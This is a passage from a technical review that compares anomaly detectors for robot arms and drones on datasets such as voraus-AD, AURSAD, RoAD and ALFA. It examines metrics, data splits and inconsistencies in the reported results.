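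The researchers identified 12 types of anomaly using fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a harmful outcome to its possible causes. After watching demonstration videos, the volunteers produced many of these anomalies by touching the robot, eating aggressively, knocking the spoon, making noise or hiding their faces from the camera. Each volunteer chose the timing and the force. The experimenters or the robot produced the rest, and the order of normal and anomalous feedings was random. The only three types that began in the robot were a spoon that missed the mouth, a spoon that hit the person and a frozen system, so the trial mostly tested the detection of unusual events around a robot that was working properly.

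The test used only 352 of the 1,555 feedings. These came from eight people, all involved yogurt and a silicone spoon, and 160 were anomalous. The other 1,203 were normal feedings from 16 other volunteers, with foods from yogurt to watermelon chunks, and were used only to pre-train the networks. The researchers trained on seven of the eight people, tested on the eighth and repeated this for each person, so no detector was tested on someone whose data it had been trained on.

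There were five baselines. One guessed at random. A one-class support vector machine drew a boundary around the normal data. HMM-GP, the team's own earlier method, used a hidden Markov model, which treats the task as a sequence of hidden stages, each with its typical readings. The last two were a plain autoencoder and EncDec-AD, the LSTM autoencoder. The detectors received either 4 features that the researchers had designed by hand (sound energy, one joint torque, accumulated force and the distance from spoon to mouth) or all 17 raw signals. These were their AUROCs:

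| Input | Random | One-class SVM | HMM-GP | Autoencoder | EncDec-AD | LSTM-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 features | 0.5121 | 0.7427 | 0.8121 | 0.8123 | 0.7995 | 0.8564 |
| 17 signals | 0.5052 | 0.7376 | did not train | 0.8012 | 0.8075 | 0.8710 |

On the 4 features, the LSTM-VAE beat HMM-GP by 0.044. In Park, Hoshi and Kemp's results, replacing those features with 17 signals raised the LSTM-VAE's score by only 0.015. They give this gain as 0.064 in their introduction, but that is the LSTM-VAE's lead over EncDec-AD when both used the 17 signals.

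That small gain could come from the 17 raw signals or from pre-training on the 1,203 extra feedings, because the networks that used the signals also had the pre-training. If each feeding counts once, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.86 is about 0.02 with this many feedings, so a gain of 0.015 could easily be chance. The plain autoencoder did slightly worse with the raw signals than with the features. The experiment better supports a practical advantage of the LSTM-VAE, which reached its best score without anyone designing features, while HMM-GP could not train on 17 signals because of numerical underflow.

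### Twelve faults on one pick-and-place task

Factory robots suit such detectors because they run the same program all day. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Industrial Robots using Sliding-Window Convolutional Variational Autoencoder*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a VAE for a KUKA KR6R arm. It slides a window along 12 signals and processes it with convolutions, small filters that respond to local patterns. They reported that it detected anomalies on the arm. Like the feeding trial, their experiment included people interfering with the robot by hand, which usually changes the signals a great deal.

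Brockmann, Rudolph and colleagues (2023), in *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection in Robot Applications*, chose faults that are harder to detect. They reasoned that a collaborative robot, which is designed to work next to people, already stops itself when something goes badly wrong. Their six-jointed arm used its camera to find a can on a conveyor, picked it up with a vacuum gripper and put it down elsewhere. Each run took about 11 seconds, and the researchers recorded 130 signals 500 times a second. They collected 2,122 runs: 948 normal ones for training, and 419 normal and 755 faulty ones for testing.

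There were 12 types of faulty run. To imitate wear, the researchers strapped foam across a joint to add friction, or altered the firmware so that one motor ran less efficiently. They also hung weights of 115 to 500 grams on the arm, changed the weight of the can, switched the gripper off, and let the arm brush against foam, cardboard or a hanging cable. To prevent a detector from using the time of recording to distinguish faulty runs from normal ones, they warmed the robot up for half an hour before each session and alternated normal and faulty test runs.

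Brockmann and colleagues compared seven detectors, each giving one score per run, and computed the AUROC for each fault type. The table shows four of the detectors on six of the types. MVT-Flow, a normalizing flow, is their own detector. The hidden Markov model is different from HMM-GP.

| Fault | Runs | LSTM-VAE | Convolutional autoencoder | Hidden Markov model | MVT-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
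| Less efficient motor | 89 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.937 | 0.998 |
| Friction on a joint | 144 | 0.887 | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.966 |
| Gripper misses the can | 11 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.953 |
| Can lost on the way | 74 | 0.704 | 0.726 | 0.888 | 0.962 |
| Wrong can weight | 80 | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Collision with a cable | 48 | 0.773 | 0.796 | 0.918 | 0.847 |
| Mean of all 12 types | 755 | 0.867 | 0.852 | 0.874 | 0.936 |

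The LSTM-VAE outperformed a hidden Markov model in the feeding trial but not here, where it was at a disadvantage. Brockmann and colleagues' own implementation had trouble with 130 signals at high sampling rates, so they ran it at 10 Hz and the other detectors at 100 Hz. When the arm drops the can, the torque on one joint oscillates briefly, and a 10 Hz record can miss most of that oscillation. MVT-Flow also did worse at 10 Hz than at 50 Hz.

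The reimplementation also exposed a weakness in scoring by likelihood. When a signal stayed constant for part of a run, the network learned a tiny standard deviation for it, which raised the likelihood enormously, and reconstructed the other signals poorly. Brockmann and colleagues had to add a minimum standard deviation of 0.05.

The ranking of the two autoencoders depends on the averaging method. Brockmann and colleagues give each fault type equal weight because the mix of faults in their laboratory is arbitrary. The 11 runs with a missed can therefore count as much as the 144 with added friction. If every faulty run counts equally instead, the convolutional autoencoder averages 0.860 and the LSTM-VAE 0.840, which reverses their order in the table. The hidden Markov model then averages 0.892. A gap of one or two points between detectors on this data set is little help in choosing which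 one to install.

A much smaller model performs nearly as well as both autoencoders. *FactoryNet* (2026) describes a network that receives the commanded position, velocity and acceleration of each joint and predicts the six motor torques. The anomaly score is the average prediction error over a run. With 24 signals instead of 130 and the same 948 training runs, the network reached a mean AUROC of 0.832. Like a forecaster, it cannot predict well by copying its inputs, because they do not include the torques.

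### Screws, plugs and thresholds

Faults are harder to detect in tasks that involve contact, because even a healthy robot produces large and varying forces. Leporowski, Tola and colleagues (2021), in *AURSAD*, recorded a small UR3e arm moving screws between two metal plates. Of the 2,045 runs, 1,420 were normal, 221 had a screw with a damaged thread, 183 had a washer over the hole, 218 had no screw and 3 had a damaged hole. The researchers made the damaged screws by filing down ten screws. For most of the missing screws, they had the robot wait above the hole instead of picking one up, but they also included runs in which it accidentally failed to pick one up. They varied the positions of the faults on the plate, because a network could otherwise learn that screws in a certain row are always missing.

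Leporowski and colleagues tested two supervised classifiers on identifying the type of each run. Using all 125 signals, an LSTM labelled every run as a missing screw and averaged an F1 of 0.05, while a network with an attention mechanism averaged 0.43. After PCA reduced the signals to 60 dimensions, the LSTM averaged 0.45 and the attention network 0.71. Extra channels can therefore worsen classification when there are few training runs. The attention network recognised missing screws with an F1 of 0.94, but scored only 0.53 for damaged screws and 0.49 for washers. The damaged-screw score may still overstate its ability, because all 221 damaged-screw runs used the same ten screws and the network could have learned the marks of those particular screws.

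Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, asked whether one method could serve several contact tasks. They trained a VAE separately on each of three:

- Cabling: an arm steered by a policy learned from human demonstrations plugged a cable into an electric stove (20 normal runs and 50 faulty ones).
- Screwing: an arm following fixed positions screwed together parts of a car battery housing (140 normal, 40 faulty).
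- Polishing: an arm pressing with a controlled force sanded cast aluminium (30 normal, 50 faulty).

The faults included a person pushing the wrist, a plug turned the wrong way, a blocked screw hole and the wrong grade of sandpaper. In cabling, the AUROC was 0.98 or more for four of the five faults and 0.78 for the fifth, a displaced workpiece. In screwing, the VAE's AUROC was 0.97 for a misaligned screwdriver, 0.96 for a blocked hole, 0.84 for a hole without a thread, and 0.52, close to chance, for a missing screw.

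A missing screw was the easiest fault in AURSAD. This is compatible with the VAE's result, because the AURSAD classifiers had labelled examples and the screwdriver's torque, while the VAE received only the position, velocity and force of the tool. In the cabling task, the VAE detected a missing plug with an AUROC of 0.99. There it also received the gripper's position, and the force varied by only 0.2 newtons in an average run without a plug, compared with 7 newtons in a normal run. Whether any input channel registers the fault can matter more than the choice of network.

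Grambow and colleagues compared architectures only on the displaced workpiece. The VAE beat a plain autoencoder and a version with Chen and colleagues' convolutions, but an autoencoder with a smaller code did about as well as the VAE and varied less. Window length made a larger difference, with an AUROC of 0.78 for one second of data and below 0.4 for 0.2 seconds or less. More training data did not reliably help. Over all cabling faults, the AUROC was 0.85 with 5 demonstrations, 0.86 with 10 and 0.78 with 20. The researchers suspect this is because some demonstrations were better than others.

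They also had to choose a threshold without faulty data, so they set each channel's limit to its largest reconstruction error in normal runs held out from training. The detector raised an alarm when any channel crossed its limit. For a person pushing the arm during cabling, this gave an F1 of 0.54, while the best possible threshold for that fault gave 0.99. An AUROC close to 1 means that a good threshold exists, but the normal runs were not enough to find it. When the detector ran live, small differences in the arm's starting position also set off false alarms.

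### Faulty runs that are easier to copy

The results were worst for polishing. The VAE detected a push on the wrist with an AUROC of 0.93 and a hard obstacle on the surface with 0.71, but the AUROCs for rough surfaces, a displaced part and the wrong sandpaper were 0.27, 0.37 and 0.14. Grambow and colleagues point out that the force varies a lot in normal polishing and that these three faults change it little. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but 0.14 means that the network usually reconstructed the faulty data better than the normal data.

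The same reversal appears more clearly in Mascolini, Gaiardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Arm Dataset (RoAD)*. A seven-jointed KUKA arm in a Verona laboratory moved a Lego Duplo brick between a pallet and a storage area, in 30 different movements. The researchers trained the detectors on about six and a half hours of normal work. They then made three kinds of faulty recording. In the first, a person bumped into the arm now and then. In the second, the arm carried an extra 750 grams, though its settings allowed for only 500. In the third, it ran at 50% or 75% of its normal speed, with occasional collisions. The AUROCs count individual time steps:

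| Detector | Collisions | Extra weight | Changed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| VAE | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| OmniAnomaly (recurrent network with a VAE) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Readings used directly as the score | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression trained on labels | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Mascolini and colleagues attribute the low scores to the slower movement of the arm, which produces smoother signals that a network can copy more easily. One of their checks supports this. When they used the raw readings as the anomaly score, with no learning, the result was also well below 0.5 for the extra weight and the changed speed. The faulty recordings apparently contained smaller readings, and reconstruction error tends to be lower for smaller signals.

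The supervised result is less impressive than it looks. Every time step of the extra-weight recording counts as faulty, so the comparison is between one 31-minute recording and one separate normal recording of about two hours. The 86 channels include the temperature of each joint, so a classifier trained on the first half of the test data and scored on the second could get far by recognising the session. Brockmann and colleagues' warm-ups and alternating runs guard against this. Differences between sessions could also partly explain the autoencoders' poor scores, although Isolation Forest did reasonably well on the same recordings.

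The results on voraus-AD and RoAD are compatible because the two datasets contain different kinds of fault. In voraus-AD, most faults add something to a run, such as friction, a bump or a heavier load, and the arm still tries to follow the same path in the same time. In two of RoAD's three scenarios, the fault lasts for the whole recording, and in one of them it slows the robot down. An autoencoder is a reasonable choice for faults like those in voraus-AD, but it is risky for these RoAD faults unless the detector also raises an alarm for unusually low reconstruction errors.

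### From a repeated task to ordinary work

Because the researchers caused each fault themselves, these experiments can show how the same detector responds to the same fault at several strengths and in dozens of runs, which logs from service rarely can. They can also show which features of a task make detection harder. In *An Experimental Comparison of Anomaly Detection Methods for Collaborative Robot Manipulators*, Graabaek, Ancker and colleagues (2023) recorded 600 normal pick-and-place runs and 80 with external disturbances. They tested methods light enough to run on the robot's own computer, including nearest-neighbour methods and an autoencoder with a small code, and several did well. Giving a detector the current step of the robot's program improved the detection of some anomalies. Detection got worse when the program had rarely used branches, when the robot touched its surroundings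 and when its path varied at random.

Much of the work outside a laboratory meets those three conditions. A delivery drone takes a rare branch whenever it diverts to another landing site, and wind changes its path on every flight. A detector's score of 0.95 on a fixed cycle is little basis for predicting its score in such work.

Normal behaviour is hard to define for mobile robots. Brockmann and colleagues describe a VAE by Azzalini, Bonali and Amigoni (2021) for autonomous robots that arranges its codes by progress through the task, much like the moving prior used for the feeding robot. It reduces labelling because it needs only a small set of records known to be normal and learns the rest from unlabelled ones. However, progress is only defined for tasks with a beginning and an end.

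The share of faulty runs is also unrealistically high, at 64% in the voraus-AD test set and 45% in the feeding trial. In a factory, an arm that repeats an 11-second cycle continuously completes about 330 runs an hour. A false-alarm rate of 5%, which would look respectable in a laboratory evaluation, would produce about 16 false alarms an hour. If real faults occurred once a week, nearly every alarm would be false.

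Grambow and colleagues used the same method for several tasks but trained a new network and set new thresholds for each, so their good scores don't show that one trained detector works on all of them. Brockmann and colleagues argue that results on their data should transfer because seven of their 12 fault types, such as friction and collisions, can occur on any robot. That is plausible, but their experiment used one arm doing one job. *RoboVAD* (2026) tests detectors on tasks and types of anomaly that were missing from training, but these detectors use video of the arm instead of its logs.

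A detector moved to new work also cannot detect that its training no longer applies. Gupta and colleagues suggest that monitoring the assumptions behind "normal" directly can be more effective. For a bench robot, the experimenter does this by hand, keeping the table, lighting and program the same between runs.

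## Real flights with faults triggered on purpose

Experimenters can't keep the wind constant between outdoor flights, but they can choose when a fault begins. ALFA, the best-known collection of such flights, includes the engine cuts near Pittsburgh. Kabaoglu and Sariel call it the most commonly used data set of drone anomalies, so its limits affect much of the published work.

### What ALFA contains

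All the flights come from one aeroplane at one airport. Keipour and colleagues added four parameters to its autopilot software. One cut the engine. Another froze the elevator (which controls pitch) in its level position, a third did the same to one or both ailerons (which control roll), and the fourth froze the rudder (which swings the nose) in the middle or at either end of its travel. While the aeroplane flew a programmed route, an operator on the ground set one of the parameters by radio. The parameters only took effect in autonomous mode, so all the controls worked again as soon as the safety pilot took over.

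The processed part of the data set has 47 flights:

| Fault | Flights | Normal flight (s) | Flight after the fault (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine cut | 23 | 2,282 | 362 |
| One or both ailerons stuck | 8 | 736 | 450 |
| Rudder stuck to one side | 3 | 167 | 41 |
| Elevator stuck level | 2 | 181 | 23 |
| Rudder and ailerons stuck | 1 | 116 | 27 |
| None | 10 | 558 | – |
| Sum of the rows | 47 | 4,040 | 903 |
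| Total as printed | 47 | 3,935 | 777 |

The abstract of the ALFA paper lists 23 engine failures and 24 scenarios with other faults, but those 24 are 14 control-surface faults plus the 10 fault-free flights. Kabaoglu and Sariel repeat the figure of 24 in their review. The ALFA paper's printed totals of 3,935 and 777 seconds are also lower than the sums of the table rows. The rows are probably right, because Sezgin (2026), in *Federated Flight Anomaly Detection with Self-Supervised Forecasting*, put all 47 flights on a 10 Hz grid and got 49,165 samples, or 4,917 seconds. That is close to the 4,943 seconds in the rows and about 200 more than the printed totals combined.

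One flight also seems to lack its fault label. Wang and colleagues found 36 faulty flights, 10 fault-free ones and one without ground truth. They counted eight aileron labels, but there should be nine according to the table, so the unlabelled flight most likely had a stuck aileron. Sezgin counted 36 failed flights and 11 normal ones. If the eleventh normal flight is the unlabelled one, the detector probably treated a faulty flight as healthy.

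The stretches after a fault in ALFA are short, averaging 24 seconds overall and 16 for engine cuts. A detector that needs half a minute to notice an engine cut would miss most of them, and the data can't be used to tell whether it would have raised an alarm later. Keipour and colleagues left out faults that could have destroyed the aircraft, such as an elevator jammed fully down. They included only faults that began suddenly, with no gradual wear and no sensor faults. Other datasets include some of the missing kinds of fault. UAV-FD has chipped rotor blades, BASiC has six kinds of sensor failure, and RflyMAD has 11 types of multicopter fault.

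The main shortage for normal-only training is fault-free flight. The ten flights without a fault last 558 seconds in total. Researchers who want more have to add the healthy stretches of the faulty flights, another 3,482 seconds, which is reasonable as long as no flight supplies both training and test data.

### A linear model fitted during the flight

Keipour and colleagues first ran a detector that needs no training data, on an early set of 22 of these flights. During flight, it learns the relation between a command and the aircraft's response. The command might be the roll angle the autopilot sets, and the response the difference between that angle and the measured one. The model predicts the next response as a weighted sum of the commands and responses from the last second (25 samples).

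The weights come from recursive least squares. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible over a whole data set. The recursive version gets to the same place by correcting the weights a little after every sample. If φ is the list of recent commands and responses, θ the list of weights and P a matrix that expresses how uncertain the weights still are, each new response y leads to four steps:

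1. Compute the prediction error, e = y − φᵀθ.
2. Compute the gain, L = Pφ / (1 + φᵀPφ).
3. Correct the weights: θ becomes θ + L·e.
4. Reduce the uncertainty: P becomes P − Lφᵀ P.

The detector also keeps a running standard deviation of the errors. It divides each new error by that number to get a Z-score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 4.5.

An invented example with a single weight shows why a sudden fault stands out. Suppose the model predicts measured roll as 0.95 times commanded roll, after 200 samples with commands of about 10°. P is then about 1/(200 · 10²), or 0.00005, and the gain is about 0.0005. The autopilot commands 10°, the model predicts 9.5° and the sensor measures 9.7°. The error of 0.2° moves the weight from 0.95 to 0.9501. If errors usually have a standard deviation of 0.4°, the Z-score is 0.5. Then an aileron jams and the aircraft reaches only 4°. The error is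 −5.5°, nearly 14 standard deviations, but the weight drops only to 0.947. Because the model hardly adapts to the fault, the next samples also raise the alarm.

If a fault develops slowly, each slightly larger error goes into the running standard deviation, which grows along with the fault, so the Z-score may never reach 4.5. Keipour and colleagues therefore restrict the method to abrupt faults.

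The detector classified 19 of the 22 flights correctly. Its average detection delay was 0.21 seconds for a stuck rudder, 0.36 for the elevator, 2.28 for an engine cut and 3.31 for the ailerons. Across all faults, the delay averaged 2.02 seconds, and the longest was 5.6 seconds. The delays probably differ because a rudder pushed fully to one side turns the aircraft at once, while an aileron stuck in neutral has little effect until the autopilot next commands a roll.

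The two false alarms are about as many as this threshold should produce if the errors follow a normal distribution. A Z-score beyond ±4.5 would then occur by chance about 7 times in a million checks. The method checks four signals 25 times a second, so that works out to one false alarm every 25 minutes, and the 22 flights total 29 minutes. Two in 29 minutes is about four an hour, which would be a nuisance to someone operating the aircraft all day.

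### The stacked autoencoder

Park and colleagues tested a neural network on ALFA in 2021. They reduced each log to 18 channels: velocity, rotation rates, accelerations, magnetic field, air pressure, battery temperature, the errors in altitude, airspeed and tracking, and the distance to the next waypoint. For every quarter of a second they picked one value per channel at random, so that channels with different sampling rates would have the same number of values. They scaled each channel from 0 to 1 and trained the network, an autoencoder with several layers, on safe flights only. The network evaluates each quarter-second separately.

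They also ran the method on a simulated quadcopter in two cyberattacks that both ended in a crash. In one, the attacker sent false GPS signals, and in the other, a flood of messages blocked the control link (a denial-of-service attack).

| Data | Fault | Safe points | Faulty points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadcopter | False GPS signals | 2,368 | 41 | 0.997 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Denial of service | 6,203 | 45 | 0.963 |
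| ALFA | Rudder | 207 | 345 | 0.932 |
| ALFA | Elevator | 253 | 355 | 0.808 |
| ALFA | Engine | 199 | 297 | 0.765 |
| ALFA | Aileron | 263 | 545 | 0.751 |

An AUROC of 0.75 is far from enough for an alarm that makes its decision several times a second.

Park and colleagues attribute the difference to recovery. Nothing corrected the simulated quadcopter after the attack, so it lost control and its logs became erratic. The ALFA aircraft kept flying after the fault, so its logs stayed close to normal. They support this with plots that reduce the channels to two dimensions, where the safe and faulty points form separate groups for the rudder and elevator faults and partly overlap for the aileron and engine faults.

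I̶n̶ ̶o̶u̶t̶l̶i̶n̶e̶ the explanation is plausible, and the linear detector adds some support.

Its detection delays rank the four faults in the same order as the autoencoder's scores, with rudder easiest to detect, then elevator, engine and aileron. The two methods are very different, so the matching order is strong evidence that some faults disturb the flight less than others.

Park and colleagues credit the safety pilot with the recovery on ALFA, but the pilot can't have hidden the fault. The controls work again once the pilot takes over, and the processed flights contain only autonomous flying. The autopilot hid the fault by correcting for it with the controls it had left. The flights also differ from the quadcopter's in other ways. One aircraft was simulated and the other real, they had 34 and 18 channels, and the 41 faulty points for the false GPS signals cover only about ten seconds.

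The choice of channels may matter as much as recovery. The network's 18 channels leave out the commanded and measured roll and pitch angles, which the linear detector relied on. A roll of 4° is normal on its own but can indicate a fault if the autopilot commanded 10°.

The test set is hard to reconstruct. At four points a second, its 355 elevator-fault points would cover 89 seconds, but the processed flights contain only 23 seconds with a stuck elevator. The rudder points also cover about twice the time available. The extra points may come from ALFA's raw recordings.

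### Later detectors trained on normal data

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection of UAV State Data*, used the same 18 channels with a one-class kernel method, which has no layers to train. A kernel is a function that gives a number near 1 for two similar samples and near 0 for two very different ones. Training solves one system of equations to find a weight for each normal training sample, so that the weighted sum of any training sample's similarities to the whole set is close to 1. A new sample that resembles none of them gets a sum near 0. The anomaly score is the sum's distance from 1, and the threshold is set so that 1% of the training samples score above it.

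Their best version reached an F1 between 0.994 and 0.996 on all four fault types. These scores aren't comparable with the autoencoder's much lower ones, because F1 here appears to treat normal samples as the class to find. If so, a detector that called everything normal would get 0.93 on these test sets for engine faults, 0.80 for ailerons, 0.94 for elevators and 0.89 for rudders. Isolation Forest, one of the baselines, got 0.92, 0.79, 0.94 and 0.94, which is about the same for every fault type except rudders.

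The split also makes the test easier. Half of the normal samples went into training and the other half into the test, so a training sample and a test sample can come from the same flight, a quarter of a second apart. As printed, the kernel in the best version also includes a factor that shrinks as the row numbers of two samples get further apart. If the faulty samples come last in the test set, their row numbers alone would make them look unlike the training data.

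Autoencoders remained popular for this problem, for example in Dhakal, Bosma and colleagues' *UAV Fault and Anomaly Detection Using Autoencoders* (2023). In *Transformer-Based Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots* (2025), Villaboni, Bazzani and colleagues applied a transformer called Sentinel to ALFA. One half of Sentinel relates channels to each other and the other half relates stretches of time. Sentinel's F1 score averaged 88.6%, against 86.2% for the best rival, on five other data sets of server, spacecraft and water-treatment records. On ALFA they studied the attention weights instead.

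The study compared the attention weights in normal flight with those after an engine cut, for each pair of channels, using a significance test and a measure of effect size. Ground speed appeared in 147 notable patterns after the cut and 86 before it, and attention moved towards the earliest part of the window. These changes could help an engineer decide where to look, but they aren't evidence that the model detects faults. The 30 channels give 900 ordered pairs in each segment of the window, so about 45 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level unless the analysis corrects for multiple comparisons.

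Sezgin's study from October 2026 is the most informative test of normal-only training on ALFA, because it holds out whole flights and counts false alarms. A 64-unit LSTM takes in five seconds of data from 52 channels and predicts the next tenth of a second, and the squared prediction error is the anomaly score. The channels include commanded and measured angles but leave out four tracking errors that the autopilot computes, because a control fault shows up in them almost directly. The stacked autoencoder's 18 channels include errors of this kind.

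Sezgin mainly tested whether separate groups could train a shared detector without pooling their logs, by splitting the flights into 13 recording sessions, training a copy of the network on each and repeatedly averaging the copies. The averaged network performed as well as one trained on all the sessions together, with an AUROC of 0.908 against 0.904. All 13 sessions come from the same aircraft, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would work for a fleet of different drones.

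Errors drift with wind and trim, so Sezgin rescaled each score by the median and spread of the scores in a 30-second window that ended 5 seconds earlier. With this rescaling and a single threshold for all sessions, false alarms fell from 202 to 66 an hour, and the detector still raised an alarm in 87.2% of the failed flights, with a median delay of 0.72 seconds. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to about 8 an hour, but it detected 82.8% of the failed flights and raised the median delay to 3.38 seconds.

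Detection rates at high alarm rates mean little on flights this short. If alarms came at random, about three quarters of 24-second stretches would contain at least one at 202 alarms an hour, and more than a third would at 66 an hour. At 8 an hour, only about 5% would, so the 82.8% detection rate is the result that shows real detection.

The neural network isn't clearly better than Keipour's linear model, which detected 15 of 17 faults (88%) with about four false alarms an hour and a mean delay of 2 seconds. The comparison is rough because the linear model ran on fewer flights, its designers counted at most one false alarm per flight, and they may have chosen the threshold after seeing the same flights. Still, no published result on ALFA shows that a neural network trained on normal data beats a linear model with four well-chosen signals.

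### Detectors trained on labelled faults

*FG-DeformT* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer that can shift its attention slightly forwards or backwards in time, separately for different groups of features. The idea is that a fault reaches some channels later than others. On held-out flights, the model reached an F1 of 0.933, compared with 0.616 for an LSTM and 0.623 for an ordinary transformer. On a random split of windows, where leakage helps every model, all scored close to 0.98 or higher.

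The 0.933 is less impressive given that 82.5% of the windows count as anomalous. A detector that always raises an alarm would get a precision of 0.825, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.90. The LSTM and the ordinary transformer did much worse than that. The 82.5% share is also odd, since only about 18% of the flight time in ALFA comes after a fault. Unless He and colleagues sampled the faulty stretches far more densely, their anomalous class must include a lot of healthy flight.

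The paper's control experiment suggests that the time shifts explain little of the lead. With the shifts fixed at zero, the model scored 0.935 in a separate set of runs, compared with 0.965 with them, and scores varied by 0.05 to 0.07 between folds. Without the shifts, the model is close to an ordinary transformer, so most of the gap to the 0.623 must come from something else, such as training settings.

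They then trained the model to name the type of fault. It was right for 78% of windows but failed to recognise elevator faults. Only 110 of the 5,446 windows had an elevator fault, so a classifier could miss all of them and still be 98% accurate. This is a reason for caution about the accuracy reported by Lv (2026) in *Physical information embedded dual residual network for UAV actuators fault diagnosis*. The detector, PIEDRN, builds knowledge of how an aircraft moves into the network to bring out small faults in noisy data. Its accuracy at diagnosing faults on ALFA and a second data set, FW-UAV, was above 96% throughout and as high as 99.3%.

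Wang and colleagues compared TGTV with 11 other detectors on the same held-out flights. TGTV had the best AUPRC, 0.976, but LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees, reached 0.972. The LSTM-VAE scored 0.768 and found about half of the faulty windows. Labels don't fully explain its lower score, because DAGMM, which combines an autoencoder with a mixture of normal distributions and is designed to work without labels, scored 0.963.

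In that paper, removing any one of TGTV's three main parts lowered its AUPRC to about 0.70, far below the 0.947 of a plain LSTM. This is hard to understand, because a model that still has two of its three parts should not normally do so much worse than a simple network. The reduced versions may have needed different settings that they weren't given, in which case the experiment overstates what each part contributes.

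### Which of the ALFA results can be compared

| Detector | Training data | Fault labels in training | Split | Unit of scoring | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (Keipour and colleagues) | The current flight | No | Each of 22 flights separately | Flight | Precision and recall | 0.88 and 0.88 |
| Stacked autoencoder (Park and colleagues) | Safe flights | No | Test set for each fault type | 0.25 s | AUROC | 0.75 to 0.93 |
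| One-class kernel (Hu and colleagues) | Half of the normal samples | No | By sample | 0.25 s | F1, apparently for normal samples | 0.994 to 0.996 |
| Sentinel (Villaboni and colleagues) | Normal data | No | – | – | None on ALFA | Attention weights only |
| LSTM forecaster (Sezgin) | Healthy parts of the training flights | No | Whole flights | 0.1 s, within each flight | AUROC | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| The same, strict setting | The same | No | Whole flights | Flight | Failed flights detected | 82.8% |
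| FG-DeformT (He and colleagues) | Labelled windows | Yes | Whole flights | Window | F1 | 0.933 |
| TGTV (Wang and colleagues) | Labelled flights | Yes | Whole flights | 4 s window | F1 and AUPRC | 0.920 and 0.976 |
| LSTM-VaE, same test | – | Not by design | Whole flights | 4 s window | F1 and AUPRC | 0.606 and 0.768 |
| PIEDRN (Lv) | ALFA and FW-UAV | Yes | – | – | Accuracy of diagnosis | 96% to 99.3% |

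Only scores from the same paper can be safely compared. TGTV and the LSTM-VAE ran on the same windows of the same flights, so the gap between their scores is real, at least for these flights and settings. The stacked autoencoder's four AUROCs can also be compared with each other, as can the scores that Hu and colleagues computed for their own baselines.

Even when rows from different papers share a metric and a similar split, other differences between them can affect the score more than the detectors do. On held-out flights, FG-DeformT has an F1 by window of 0.933 and TGTV has 0.920. TGTV's accuracy, recall and F1 imply that about 17% of its windows were faulty. A detector that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of about 0.29 on those windows and 0.90 on FG-DeformT's, so TGTV's result is far better despite its slightly lower F1.

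The two AUROC rows have a similar problem. Sezgin computed AUROC within each failed flight and then averaged, so high scores throughout a flight, perhaps because of strong wind, don't lower the result. Park and colleagues pooled the points for each fault type. Their network also had about a third as many channels. The linear model and the strict setting of the forecaster are the closest match between papers, since both have per-flight results and neither needs labelled faults.

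### Indoor quadcopters and a shifted centre of gravity

Several groups have recently triggered faults on other aircraft. Liew, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Sharing of a Multi-Modal Indoor UAV Dataset for PHM Research*, built a four-rotor drone that flies in a room where motion-capture cameras track its exact position and orientation. PHM stands for prognostics and health management, the branch of engineering that tries to detect wear and faults before they cause a failure. Besides the usual flight log, the drone records vibration, temperature and the pilot's inputs. The group released the data with synchronised videos and its analysis code.

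Unlike ALFA, flights recorded with motion capture include a measurement of the aircraft's movement that doesn't depend on its own sensors. If the autopilot's estimate and the cameras disagree, the estimate is wrong. In a companion paper, *Data-driven Anomaly Detection for Quadcopter UAV Indoor Flight Platform*, Li, Liew and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on healthy flights and applied it to flights with injected faults. They describe the results as preliminary and report that the method can pick up subtle deviations. A detector that uses the camera data can't work outdoors, and a room has no gusts to cause false alarms, so this work is better suited to studying faults than to predicting performance in service.

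Arifin and Anifah, in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Fixed-Wing UAV Agricultural Mapping Missions Using Deep Learning*, deliberately moved the centre of gravity of a fixed-wing mapping drone, a much less dramatic fault than an engine cut. If the weight sits too far back, the aircraft becomes less stable in pitch, and small disturbances take longer to die out. It can still complete its mission, but the maps get worse.

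One study used only roll, pitch and altitude from 13 real flights. It compared three autoencoders, built with LSTM layers, gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM with fewer weights) and convolutions. All three separated the severe shifts perfectly. For mild shifts, the AUROC was 1.00 for the GRU, 0.99 for the LSTM and 0.97 for the convolutional network, which needed much less computation.

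These scores are much higher than any the stacked autoencoder achieved on ALFA, even though a mild shift in balance sounds harder to detect than an engine failure. Part of the reason may be that the detectors judge a window of several readings, in which a slow oscillation is visible. The design of the experiment may matter more. A centre of gravity normally stays fixed for a whole flight, so every window of a flight would have the same label. With 13 flights, a detector can score well by detecting other differences between them, such as the wind that day. Researchers could rule this out by alternating flights with normal and shifted settings on the same days, as Brockmann and colleagues did with their robot arm.

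## Simulated faults and their transfer to real aircraft

A study with 13 flights can hardly separate the effects of a fault from those of the day's weather, and every extra flight with a fault puts an aircraft at risk. In *Simulation-to-reality UAV Fault Diagnosis with Deep Learning*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) say they worked in a simulator because flying with a broken propeller is dangerous and costly. According to *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026), the vast majority of real-flight tests take place in controlled settings such as hovering or short missions.

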